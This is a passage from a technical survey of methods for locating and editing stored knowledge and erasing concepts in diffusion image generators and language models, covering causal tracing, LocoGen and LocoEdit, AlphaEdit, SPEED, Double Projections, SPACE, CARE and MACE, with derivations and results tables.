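Arad and colleagues' most relevant results on storage come from their search for the best layer to edit. They tried eleven layers of the text encoder on two small validation sets. Efficacy was between 91% and 99% at every layer on TIME's data and at least 99.6% at every layer on their own data. They also found that edits to facial expressions worked better in lower layers, and took this as a sign that lower layers encode emotions. Hase and colleagues' results make that inference risky, although the pattern itself may be real.

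TIME can turn a generator's roses blue by editing only $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the other method can do the same by editing only the text encoder. If a successful edit showed where the association is stored, the association would have to be stored in both places.

### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* searched directly for where knowledge is stored. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues added noise to the word embeddings of a caption's subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that Stable Diffusion no longer generated what the caption described. They then copied one layer's activations from a run without noise into the noisy run, at every denoising step, and used CLIP to measure whether the image matched the caption again. They repeated this for each of 70 layers in the U-Net and each layer of the text encoder, with captions about objects,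 styles, colors and actions.

In the U-Net, many layers could restore the picture, and which ones did depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. Most of the effective layers were self-attention layers or ResNet blocks, which process image features by convolution. Cross-attention layers were mostly ineffective, apart from one in the middle of the network that mattered for actions. In the text encoder, a single state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, restored all four attributes.

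The weak result from restoring one cross-attention layer doesn't show that cross-attention is unimportant, though it seems to count against the idea that $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold the concepts. The test only measures whether one layer is enough by itself, and the other 15 still receive the corrupted text. Restoring the single state in the text encoder may work simply because that state comes right after the point where the noise enters, so the later layers receive a readable name. In any case, a text encoder can't contain the look of a Van Gogh, only a vector that causes the image network to draw one.

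The group did have a result that supported tracing. Their editing method, Diff-QuickFix, applies the same ridge solution as TIME to the output matrix of a self-attention layer in the text encoder. Editing the first self-attention layer removed styles and objects and updated facts. For example, after an edit about the US president, the pictures' CLIP score for the old president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in any of the other eleven layers barely changed the pictures.

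Two differences between the methods may explain how this result fits with ReFACT's success at every layer tested. They edit different matrices, and they choose their targets differently. Diff-QuickFix copies what the old matrix returned for a substitute prompt, and in a later layer that copy may no longer be enough to change the final embedding. ReFACT searches for whatever value produces the right final embedding. As with the attention heads in Alpaca, a location where a simple edit works best may have no advantage when the edit is optimized.

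### Changing the prompt in a few layers

Only some models have the single state in the text encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators. They found such a state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which uses two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 as its encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net could restore the picture, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net restored it strongly.

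They therefore devised a different test, LocoGen. It corrupts nothing. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive a substitute without the style. If the style disappears from the picture, those layers control it. LocoGen slides this window over all the cross-attention layers and picks the position with the largest effect, and it uses the smallest window that passes a set threshold. The windows were two to five layers wide and began at these layers:

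| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

A handful of Stable Diffusion XL's 70 cross-attention layers determine whether a style appears. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures with and without the change, and their judgments confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because the relevant layer depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and layer 12 for "the President of the United States".

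This result can be consistent with the earlier finding that cross-attention layers hardly matter, because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether the correct text in one layer is enough to produce the concept. LocoGen tests whether the picture loses the concept when a few layers don't receive it. A layer can easily fail the first test and pass the second. LocoGen also tries every window of a given width, not only a favored one, which is the comparison Wang and Veitch found missing elsewhere.

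A successful style edit shows where the prompt's request for a style enters the image. The weights that produce the brushstrokes could be anywhere after that point. An experiment in the 2023 tracing study suggests that they are at least partly outside cross-attention. When the researchers replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after a certain ResNet block, restoring that block's activations still brought back the right object. They report this result only through example images.

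Basu and colleagues then used a method called LocoEdit to edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the layers LocoGen had selected. LocoEdit solves TIME's least-squares problem for those layers only, and maps the embedding of the subject's last token to the corresponding embedding in the substitute prompt. The edits removed styles and objects and updated facts in all four models in the table, although the effect on style was weaker in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. LocoEdit performed about as well as existing methods and better than editing every cross-attention layer.

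LocoEdit's success adds little independent evidence that the selected matrices hold the concepts. Its solution, like TIME's, amounts to changing the embedding that the selected layers receive. LocoGen's test also changes that embedding, so the edit is close to a permanent version of the test.

A failed edit doesn't prove that the knowledge is stored elsewhere, as results on DeepFloyd illustrate. LocoGen found controlling layers for each prompt, but LocoEdit didn't work on this model. In a CLIP encoder, the subject's last token summarizes the tokens before it. In T5, every token can draw on every other, so tokens after the subject also carry information about it, and an edit to one token misses them. LocoEdit may therefore have targeted the right layers but used the wrong memory key.

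Researchers have continued to look for controlling layers in newer architectures. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) located the attention layers that determine the words written in a picture, in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. LocoGen's procedure assumes that every layer receives the same text embedding, which is false for generators that update text and image together. To run LocoEdit on two such models, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* set the key and value projections to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured how much worse the pictures matched 100 ordinary captions. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in Flux. This test measures which layers matter for following prompts in general, so it can't locate a particular concept.

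### Attention as a memory in language models

In language models, the division between MLP blocks that store facts and attention that moves them has also become less clear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*. Like the earlier studies of Qwen models, they found a strong attention effect in the early layers, here roughly the first five, as well as the usual MLP effect.

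IntAttn-Edit extends MEMIT to attention layers, based on the inference that attention also stores facts. It treats the attention output matrix as a linear associative memory. The key is the combined output of the heads, and the value is what the layer adds to the hidden state. The method solves MEMIT's equation separately for MLP and attention layers and scales the two updates according to their shares of the tracing effect. Attention received a weight of 0.3 in Qwen and 0.1 in Mistral-7B.

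With 500 edits from zsRE, the success rate was 92.1% on Qwen and 86.2% on Mistral, compared with 91.1% and 83.6% for MEMIT. On a set of counterfactual statements, Mistral's rate rose from 72.2% to 77.8%. These moderate gains show that changing attention matrices can help an edit succeed, but not that the facts were stored there beforehand, for the same reasons that apply to MLP edits.

The tracing result also has another possible explanation. Early attention lets the last token of a name collect information from the tokens before it, so that the state at "Needle" represents "Space Needle". Restoring that step would help the model recall the fact even if attention stored nothing about the building. Liu and colleagues themselves describe early attention as a kind of filter and router. The single state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, an early attention output at the subject's last token,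 could have the same role.

None of this carries over easily to cross-attention. Liu and colleagues edit a matrix that acts after the heads have combined information from different tokens, whereas $W_K$ and $W_V$ act before that step, on one embedding at a time. Evidence that attention stores facts is therefore not evidence that $W_K$ and $W_V$ store concepts.

### Overwritten or suppressed

Even if an edit reaches the right place, the old fact may survive it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single way to undo many edits at once. They trained a mask, a fixed set of weight positions to set to zero in the edited matrix, on 3,000 separate edits. Training pushed the mask to make the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model close to its unedited state. They then applied the same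 mask to edits of facts that had played no part in the training:

| Method | Model | Weights set to zero in the edited layer | Original answer preferred after the edit | Original answer preferred with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
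| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% |

The mask can't have memorized facts it was never trained on, so the model must still have been able to produce them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer overrides contributions from others, since ROME changes only one layer.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the answer after the edit as before. The contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply, while later MLP blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess from attention. Holmov and colleagues call this excess overattention and say that edits succeed by hijacking attention. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because an attention layer's contribution depends on both the weight it gives a token and the vector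 it copies from that token. ROME makes that vector much larger, so the contribution would grow even if the attention weights stayed the same.

They also kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that edits need the masked weights. That is evidently true of most edits, but more than a third still succeeded with the mask in place.

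Do edits to $W_K$ and $W_V$ also leave the old concept recoverable? For TIME the answer follows from the algebra. With a single edited embedding $c$ and its replacement $c_*$, the edited matrix is $W_0A$, where

$$A=I+\frac{(c_*-c)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2},\qquad \det A=\frac{\lambda+c^\top c_*}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

$A$ has an inverse unless $c^\top c_* = -\lambda$. When it does, the embedding $A^{-1}c$ produces exactly the attention keys and values that $c$ produced before the edit, in every edited layer. In the $2\times2$ example with $\lambda=0.1$, the edited matrix no longer returns $(1,1)$ for the input $(1,1)$, but it does for an input of about $(2.82,1)$.

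The rest of the image network still responds to that output as before. A user can still generate the concept if some prompt gives an embedding close enough to $A^{-1}c$, or if the concept can enter the picture another way. The second happened with Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder. After it replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced pictures containing the Eiffel Tower.

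## Protecting other concepts: null-space and sparse edits (2024 to 2026)

UCE penalizes changes to preserved concepts but still trades them off against the edit. A stricter rule forbids these changes altogether. Language-model editing methods adopted this rule first, and image-generator methods followed, as they had with MEMIT's least-squares solve.

### Editing along unused directions

A weight change $\Delta$ leaves the output for a memory key $k_0$ as it was if $\Delta k_0=0$. The *null-space constraint* demands this for every preserved memory key at once, $\Delta K_0=0$. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, enforce it with a projection matrix $P$. They first split the second-moment matrix into its eigenvectors,

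$$C_0=K_0K_0^\top=U\Lambda U^\top,$$

and keep only the columns of $U$ whose eigenvalue is zero. With these columns as $\hat U$, the projection is $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes everything in it that a combination of preserved keys could produce. So $PK_0=0$, and

$$(W_0+\Delta P)K_0=W_0K_0$$

for any $\Delta$. The objective then needs no term for the old memory keys. For new keys $K_1$ with gaps $R$, Fang and colleagues minimize

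$$\|\Delta PK_1-R\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}.$$

Because $P$ depends only on the preserved inputs, a program computes it once and reuses it for every later edit.

In the $2\times2$ example, let $(1,0)$ be the only preserved input. The unused direction is $(0,1)$, and $P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, so the edit can respond only to the second entry of its input. That is enough, because the edited input $(1,1)$ has a second entry and $(1,0)$ does not. The full edit gives

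$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which is also ROME's answer. It returns exactly $(0,1)$ for $(1,1)$ and exactly $(1,0)$ for $(1,0)$. AlphaEdit's penalty on $\|\Delta P\|^2$ would halve the change, so the edited input would return $(0.5,1)$, but the preserved output would still be exact.

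If we also preserve $(0,1)$, $C_0$ becomes the identity, which has no zero eigenvalues, so $P=0$ and no edit is possible. UCE's soft penalty at least produced a compromise for the same requests.

### The cut-off in practice

Real layers resemble the second case. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the 16,384 dimensions of GPT-J's memory keys, so the sample very probably spans the whole space. They therefore treat every eigenvalue of $C_0$ up to $10^{-2}$ as zero. The preserved keys have small components along each direction $u$ that this opens to editing, with $u^\top C_0u\le0.01$. The proof that preserved outputs stay the same no longer holds exactly, but they should change little as long as the update isn't too large.

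The main test made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.7% from adding what amounts to one line to MEMIT's code. Most of the gain in efficacy came on Llama-3, where MEMIT had nearly collapsed. Llama-3 also kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, whereas other editing methods had reduced them to near zero by 2,000 edits.

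Even so, Llama-3 lost almost 22 points on neighboring facts. The cut-off and the Wikipedia sample may each explain part of the loss. An edit can work only if the edited subject's key has a component in the permitted directions. If a neighbor is missing from the sample, its key can also have a component in those directions, so the edit can affect that neighbor too.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, efficacy fell to 48% to 49% on all four models they tested, no better than chance. By 10,000 edits it had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama-3-8B, but not on the other two. They suggest that the edits had used up the free directions, but that would not explain a recovery. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artifact of the evaluation.

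AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy stayed below 50%. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may distort the planned change. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code seemed to repair the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from the software or the edits.

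### SPEED: fewer concepts to protect

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the projection to cross-attention. It shares an author with AlphaEdit, and the first version of its solve is AlphaEdit's with three changes. The text embeddings of retained concepts replace the Wikipedia keys, UCE's copied targets $W_0c_*$ replace the targets that AlphaEdit finds by gradient descent, and SPEED drops the term for earlier edits.

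Li and colleagues justify the hard constraint with a proof that UCE always leaves some error on the preserved concepts, but the result is false as stated. If UCE edits $(1,0)$ and preserves $(0,1)$, the output for $(0,1)$ doesn't change, whatever the ridge penalty. Some error usually remains in practice because real text embeddings overlap.

The harder problem is that the preserved concepts can use up the available directions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768, and each linearly independent concept in the preservation set takes up one. Li and colleagues use a list of 1,734 artistic styles, so a cut-off has to allow edits along directions that some of the styles use. They erased Van Gogh with AlphaEdit's unmodified objective and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between pictures from before and after the edit, where lower means less change. The average FID over four other painters was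 50.4, compared with 44.5 for UCE, so the hard constraint alone protected the other styles less well than UCE's soft one.

Three additions reversed this result:

- The edit must leave two embeddings exactly as they were, those of the marker that starts every prompt and of the empty prompt, because every picture depends on them. This lowered the average to 48.2.
- A trial erasure with no preservation set shows how far each retained concept's output would move. SPEED drops the concepts that move less than the average, which frees directions for the edit. The FID fell to 38.0.
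- SPEED then adds variations of the remaining concepts. Each is an embedding plus random noise, restricted to directions that $W_0$ shrinks the most, so that the noise barely alters the output. This brought the average down to 29.4, compared with 32.6 for unrestricted noise.

The largest gains thus came from choosing what to protect. These choices depend on $W_0$, so the edit can also differ between layers, whereas UCE applies the same transformation of the text embeddings in every layer.

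SPEED also erased Van Gogh more thoroughly than UCE. It lowered the CLIP score for his style from 28.75 to 26.29, while UCE lowered it only to 28.10. The two methods erased the cartoon character Snoopy about equally well, lowering the CLIP score from 28.5 to 23.5 with SPEED and 23.2 with UCE. SPEED disturbed four other characters less, with an average FID of 21.7 compared with 25.4 for UCE. UCE disturbed Monet less than SPEED did when Picasso was the target, and Picasso less when Monet was the target, although Li and colleagues claim that SPEED had the best preservation in every case.

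The gap widened with many targets. In the next test, on the same model, a face classifier tried to recognize erased and retained celebrities, and CLIP scored how well pictures matched ordinary captions:

| Celebrities erased | Erased, recognized: UCE | SPEED | Retained, recognized: UCE | SPEED | Caption match: UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 71.2% | 89.1% | 24.07 | 26.47 |
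| 50 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 31.9% | 88.5% | 13.45 | 26.46 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 85.5% | 13.49 | 26.22 |

The unedited model scored 89.7% on the retained celebrities and 26.53 on the captions. SPEED needed five seconds for 100 names.

Every erased name was mapped to "person", and UCE's results look like the collapse its formula predicts when many concepts share one destination. A longer list of retained names might have helped, since this one had only 100, compared with about 900 when UCE erased 100 artists with little damage.

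### Double Projections, step by step

Zhang and colleagues divide the edit into two projections. The first chooses the destination. Put the embeddings of some harmless concepts into the columns of $S$. The destination is then the point in their span closest to the embedding $c$ of the unwanted concept:

$$c_*=S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c.$$

This keeps what the unwanted concept shares with the harmless ones, so the weights need to change less. In the main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues use only one harmless concept per target and, like UCE, take its embedding as the destination. The first projection therefore does not affect their main comparison with UCE.

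The second projection computes the weight change. Let the columns of $U_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of the preserved embeddings, and let $x=U_2^\top c$ be the part of the unwanted embedding that lies there. The smallest change that reaches the target is

$$\Delta=\frac{W_0(c_*-c)\,x^\top U_2^\top}{\|x\|^2}=\frac{W_0(c_*-c)\,(Pc)^\top}{c^\top Pc},\qquad P=U_2U_2^\top.$$

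This is ROME's rank-one update with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. The null-space edit is also the limit of UCE's solution for a single concept as UCE's ridge penalty shrinks to zero, if $c$ isn't a combination of the preserved embeddings. Unlike AlphaEdit, the null-space edit doesn't penalize the size of the change, so it reaches its target exactly.

For a long preservation set, Zhang and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of the matrix of preserved embeddings and protect only the $k$ directions with the largest singular values. The edit may use all the others. They prove that the output for any preserved embedding $p$ then moves by at most

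$$\|\Delta p\|\le\|Z\|\,\sigma_{k+1},\qquad Z=\frac{W_0(c_*-c)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},$$

where $x$ is now the part of $c$ outside the protected directions and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value that the truncation discards. The update ignores the part of $p$ along the protected directions, and the remainder of $p$ is no longer than $\sigma_{k+1}$. Without truncation the bound is zero.

Protecting more directions lowers one factor of the bound, $\sigma_{k+1}$, but raises the other, the norm of $Z$, because it shortens $x$ and $\|Z\| = \|W_0(c_*-c)\|/\|x\|$. A concept that lies almost entirely within the span of the preserved ones therefore requires a very large update, which magnifies any component that the truncation missed.

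Suppose the preserved inputs in the $2\times2$ example are $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$, with singular values 1 and 0.1. Protecting only the first direction permits the full edit and moves the output for $(0,0.1)$ by 0.1, which equals the bound. If the second input is $(0,1)$ instead, both singular values are 1, and leaving its direction unprotected moves its output by 1, as far as the edited output moves.

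Zhang and colleagues compared the method with UCE on two generators. A picture classifier identified the objects, and CLIP chose among style labels:

| Test | Erased concept recognized: unedited | UCE | Double Projections | Loss on other concepts: UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten objects | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, five artists | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
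| Flux, ten objects | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

Double Projections' advantage over UCE in erasing objects from Stable Diffusion comes almost entirely from golf balls and cassette players, two names that UCE's last-token edit handles badly. On the other eight objects, the averages are 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for Double Projections. The advantage in preservation holds up better on those eight, where UCE loses 5.0 points and Double Projections loses 1.9. This is expected, since the constraint concerns only the preserved concepts.

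Preservation is still imperfect, even though the constraint is exact for every embedding it covers. Zhang and colleagues explain that a word's embedding in Stable Diffusion varies with its position and the rest of the prompt, so the layer rarely receives exactly the protected vector. Their edit to Flux acts before the prompt's words influence one another's embeddings, and it preserved other concepts better.

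### SPACE: setting most of the weights to zero

Novello and Tonello found a different weakness in closed-form edits. On the much larger Stable Diffusion XL, these edits often failed to remove the concept at all. Their explanation is that UCE's ridge penalty spreads an edit thinly over a large and redundant matrix. SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to UCE's objective $\mathcal L(W)$:

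$$\min_W\;\mathcal L(W)+\mu\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|.$$

The absolute value has a corner at zero, so setting the derivative to zero no longer gives a formula for the solution. SPACE instead uses FISTA, a standard algorithm for such problems, which repeats two operations. It takes a step of size $\gamma$ down the gradient of $\mathcal L$, starting from a point extrapolated from the last two results. Then it shrinks every weight towards zero:

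$$w\;\leftarrow\;\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\mu\gamma,\,0).$$

With $\mu\gamma=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. Computing the gradient of $\mathcal L$ requires only the text embeddings and the original matrix, so the algorithm never runs the image network. The problem is convex, so the iterations approach the best solution. Running 1,000 iterations takes less than two minutes.

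The penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to their change, $W-W_0$, so it produces a sparse matrix rather than a sparse edit to a dense one. Between 80% and 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero. This reduces storage by about 70%, but setting those weights to zero affects every prompt.

Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL and measured how often CLIP recognized each style when a prompt asked for it:

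| Method | Van Gogh | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 98% | 96% |
| SPEED | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| SPACE | 72% | 58% | 74% |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than UCE did, but it damaged Picasso's style even more than Van Gogh's. Picasso's style was damaged less in a run that erased Monet and Van Gogh together. Recognition of the two targets fell to 74% and 68%, compared with 86% and 82% for UCE, while recognition of Picasso stayed at 92%. When only Van Gogh was erased, SPEED preserved other styles about as well as UCE but removed less of Van Gogh's, although it had erased his style better than UCE in the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4.

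The results for nudity favor SPACE more clearly. On prompts designed to provoke it, 66.9% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained nudity, compared with 39.4% after UCE, 47.9% after SPEED and 21.1% after SPACE at a medium setting. On Stable Diffusion XL, the number of such pictures fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE.

Running the same number of iterations without the sparsity penalty didn't erase Van Gogh, and neither did giving the erasure term in UCE more weight. Sparsity therefore matters, but given the damage to Picasso, part of the effect may be a general loss of ability. Pruning the matrices equally hard with no concept to erase would show how large that part is. In another XL-size generator, raising $\mu$ reduced the number of nude pictures from 48 to 19, but it also made the pictures from harmless prompts differ more from the original model's.

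### Removing a direction while the model runs

Some methods leave $W_V$ alone and change the attention values it produces during generation. AdaVD records the attention value $t$ of the unwanted concept and subtracts from each prompt's attention value $v$ its component along $t$. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) argue that $t$ also describes features the concept shares with others, such as a painter's brushstrokes and colors or the general look of a celebrity's face, so removing all of $t$ damages those other concepts. Their method, CARE, records the attention values of about six concepts to keep, computes their average second-moment matrix $C$, and subtracts the component of $v$ along $d=(C+\gamma I)^{-1}t$ instead. The formula for $d$ is the familiar $C^{-1}k_*$, but uses a layer's outputs rather than its inputs. A gate applies the subtraction only where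 $v$ resembles $t$, which no fixed change to a linear layer can do. When CARE erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD, and the erasure was also stronger. If $\gamma$ is too small, however, CARE protects so much shared structure that it fails to erase Bruce Lee. Users can also easily switch off the subtraction once the model is public, as they can a filter on the finished pictures.

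## Where conditioning on text differs from recalling a fact (2024 to 2026)

The comparison between cross-attention and a language model's MLP block works well for the matrix itself, since the same least-squares algebra applies to both. In both, overlap between memory keys predicts which other outputs an edit will disturb, and preservation sets and null spaces limit the damage. Editing a U-Net generator has an advantage over MEMIT, because editing one cross-attention layer doesn't change the memory keys of the next.

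The comparison is weaker outside the projection matrix. A text encoder processes the input before it reaches the matrix, and the output must pass through a softmax and an image network before it becomes a picture.

### A concept spread over several tokens

After a ROME edit, attention in GPT's higher layers carries the subject's changed state to later words, so one change affects them all. A cross-attention edit acts after the text encoder has already copied information about the concept into other tokens, and an edit to the concept's own embedding doesn't alter those copies.

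The copies of a concept in other tokens' embeddings can be enough for the model to draw it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the text embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. With CLIP's encoder, the copies are in the end marker, the padding and any words that follow the concept, while with T5 any token can hold one.

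UCE edits the last token of the concept's name and so misses the copies. MACE starts with a solve aimed at them, which Lu and colleagues call *closed-form refinement*. To erase "airplane", a program writes prompts that contain the word and matching prompts with "sky" in its place. Let $c_i$ be the embedding of some other word in an airplane prompt, and $c_i'$ the embedding of the same word in the matching sky prompt. The new matrix minimizes

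$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0c_i'\|^2+\mu\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2,$$

where the $p_j$ are embeddings from ordinary photo captions and $\mu$ is a weight. The solution is UCE's formula with $\mu$ in front of the preservation terms. The inputs are different, though. The sum on the left leaves out "airplane" itself, because Lu and colleagues wanted to spare other concepts that share words with the target phrase.

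The trace that "airplane" leaves in a neighboring word is $r=c_i-c_i'$. The refinement fits $W_1c_i\approx W_0c_i'$. If the captions use that word in ordinary contexts, the preservation terms also keep $W_1c_i'$ close to $W_0c_i'$. Subtracting gives $W_1r\approx0$, so the trace has almost no effect on the refined matrix's output. If "airplane" leaves a similar trace in many words, the edit should also work for words that were not in the prompts, but every other input loses its component along $r$ as well.

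The name still has its own embedding, so MACE goes on to train a small low-rank weight change, an *adapter*, for each concept. It generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation network outlines the object in them. Fifty steps of gradient descent then reduce the attention that the outlined area pays to the name. A last least-squares solve merges the adapters. Lu and colleagues tested the parts by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and keeping 100 others, with a face classifier as judge:

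| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Retained celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Refinement only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Refinement, adapters merged by a weighted average | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Refinement, adapters merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, with training concentrated on late denoising steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Clearing the copies was therefore far from enough. The last row differs from the one above it because early denoising steps determine only that there will be a face, so changing them for Bill Clinton also affects Bill Murray. Every edited version includes the refinement, so we can't tell from the ablation how well the adapters would do without it.

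A comparison with UCE gives some indirect support. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object separately and also tested synonyms, such as "aircraft" for "airplane". CLIP recognized the erased object in 13.5% of images after UCE and 8.5% after MACE. With synonyms, it did so in 23.2% and 10.5%, compared with 83.6% for the unedited model. Among the first four classes, UCE did worst on airplanes, at 40.3% against MACE's 9.1%. The refinement may explain part of MACE's advantage, but MACE also trains on images and UCE doesn't.

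### Reading through a softmax

GPT adds the output of $W_{proj}$ straight to the hidden state. The outputs of $W_K$ and $W_V$ instead go through cross-attention, where a softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at some position in the image. The position reads them with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The token with the higher score is the concept's name, and the other is a later word that holds a copy of it. Now an edit to $W_K$ lowers the name's score to 0. The weights swap, and the position reads the later word more than before, although nobody edited that word's score. To follow the effect on the picture, let a single number stand for how much of the concept each attention value carries, say 1 for the name and 0.4 for the later word:

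| What the edit changes | Concept that reaches the image position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| The name's attention key | 0.56 |
| The name's attention value, set to 0 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.29 |

Editing both leaves 2.7 times as much of the concept as editing the attention value alone. A destination concept that attracted more attention than the original name would have the opposite effect. Either way, the solve can reach both of its targets exactly while the outcome still depends on tokens it didn't edit. This also gives a reason for MACE's refinement to come before its adapters. When the adapters reduce attention to the name, that attention has to move to other tokens, and the refinement has already removed most of the concept from the neighboring words.

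For small changes $\delta k_i$ and $\delta v_i$, the output at position $j$ changes by approximately

$$\delta o_j\approx\sum_i a_{ji}\,\delta v_i+\sum_i a_{ji}\,(\delta s_{ji}-\overline{\delta s}_j)\,v_i,\qquad \delta s_{ji}=\frac{q_j^\top\delta k_i}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\overline{\delta s}_j$ is the average change in score, weighted by attention. An error in an attention value matters in proportion to the attention its token receives. An error in an attention key matters only along the query, and only so far as it differs from the errors in the other keys. Adding one long vector to every attention key would give a huge squared error and leave the picture exactly as it was. On the other hand, a change of 1 in the difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7. A long query can turn a small error in a key into a change of that size, and the solve contains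 no information about queries.

One might hope to fix this by weighting the errors according to how the queries use them. Take any symmetric, invertible matrix $M$ and minimize $\sum_i (Wc_i-v_i^*)^\top M\,(Wc_i-v_i^*)$. The derivative is zero when

$$M\sum_i(Wc_i-v_i^*)\,c_i^\top=0,$$

and $M$ drops out. If the same $M$ applies to every term, the solution is the one the editor already had. To get a different matrix, the editor must weight some tokens more than others, add tokens or choose other targets.

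These problems arise only from partial edits, which include any edit to one token of a long prompt. If an edit gives every token exactly the attention keys and values of the destination prompt, any query produces the same output as it would with that prompt.

MACE's results show that $W_K$ and $W_V$ respond differently to training. With adapters on $W_K$ alone, the classifier recognized 12.7% of the erased celebrities and 80.5% of the retained ones, compared with 0.8% and 38.7% with adapters on $W_V$ alone. A likely reason is that the training objective measures attention weights, which $W_V$ can affect only indirectly, by changing the image features from which later layers compute their queries. That probably takes larger and less specific changes. Shorter training of $W_V$ did less harm. After a single step the figures were 15.4% and 82.4%, which suggests that the closed-form stages around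 the training contribute more to the erasure than the 67.8% for refinement alone would imply.

### Copied and optimized targets

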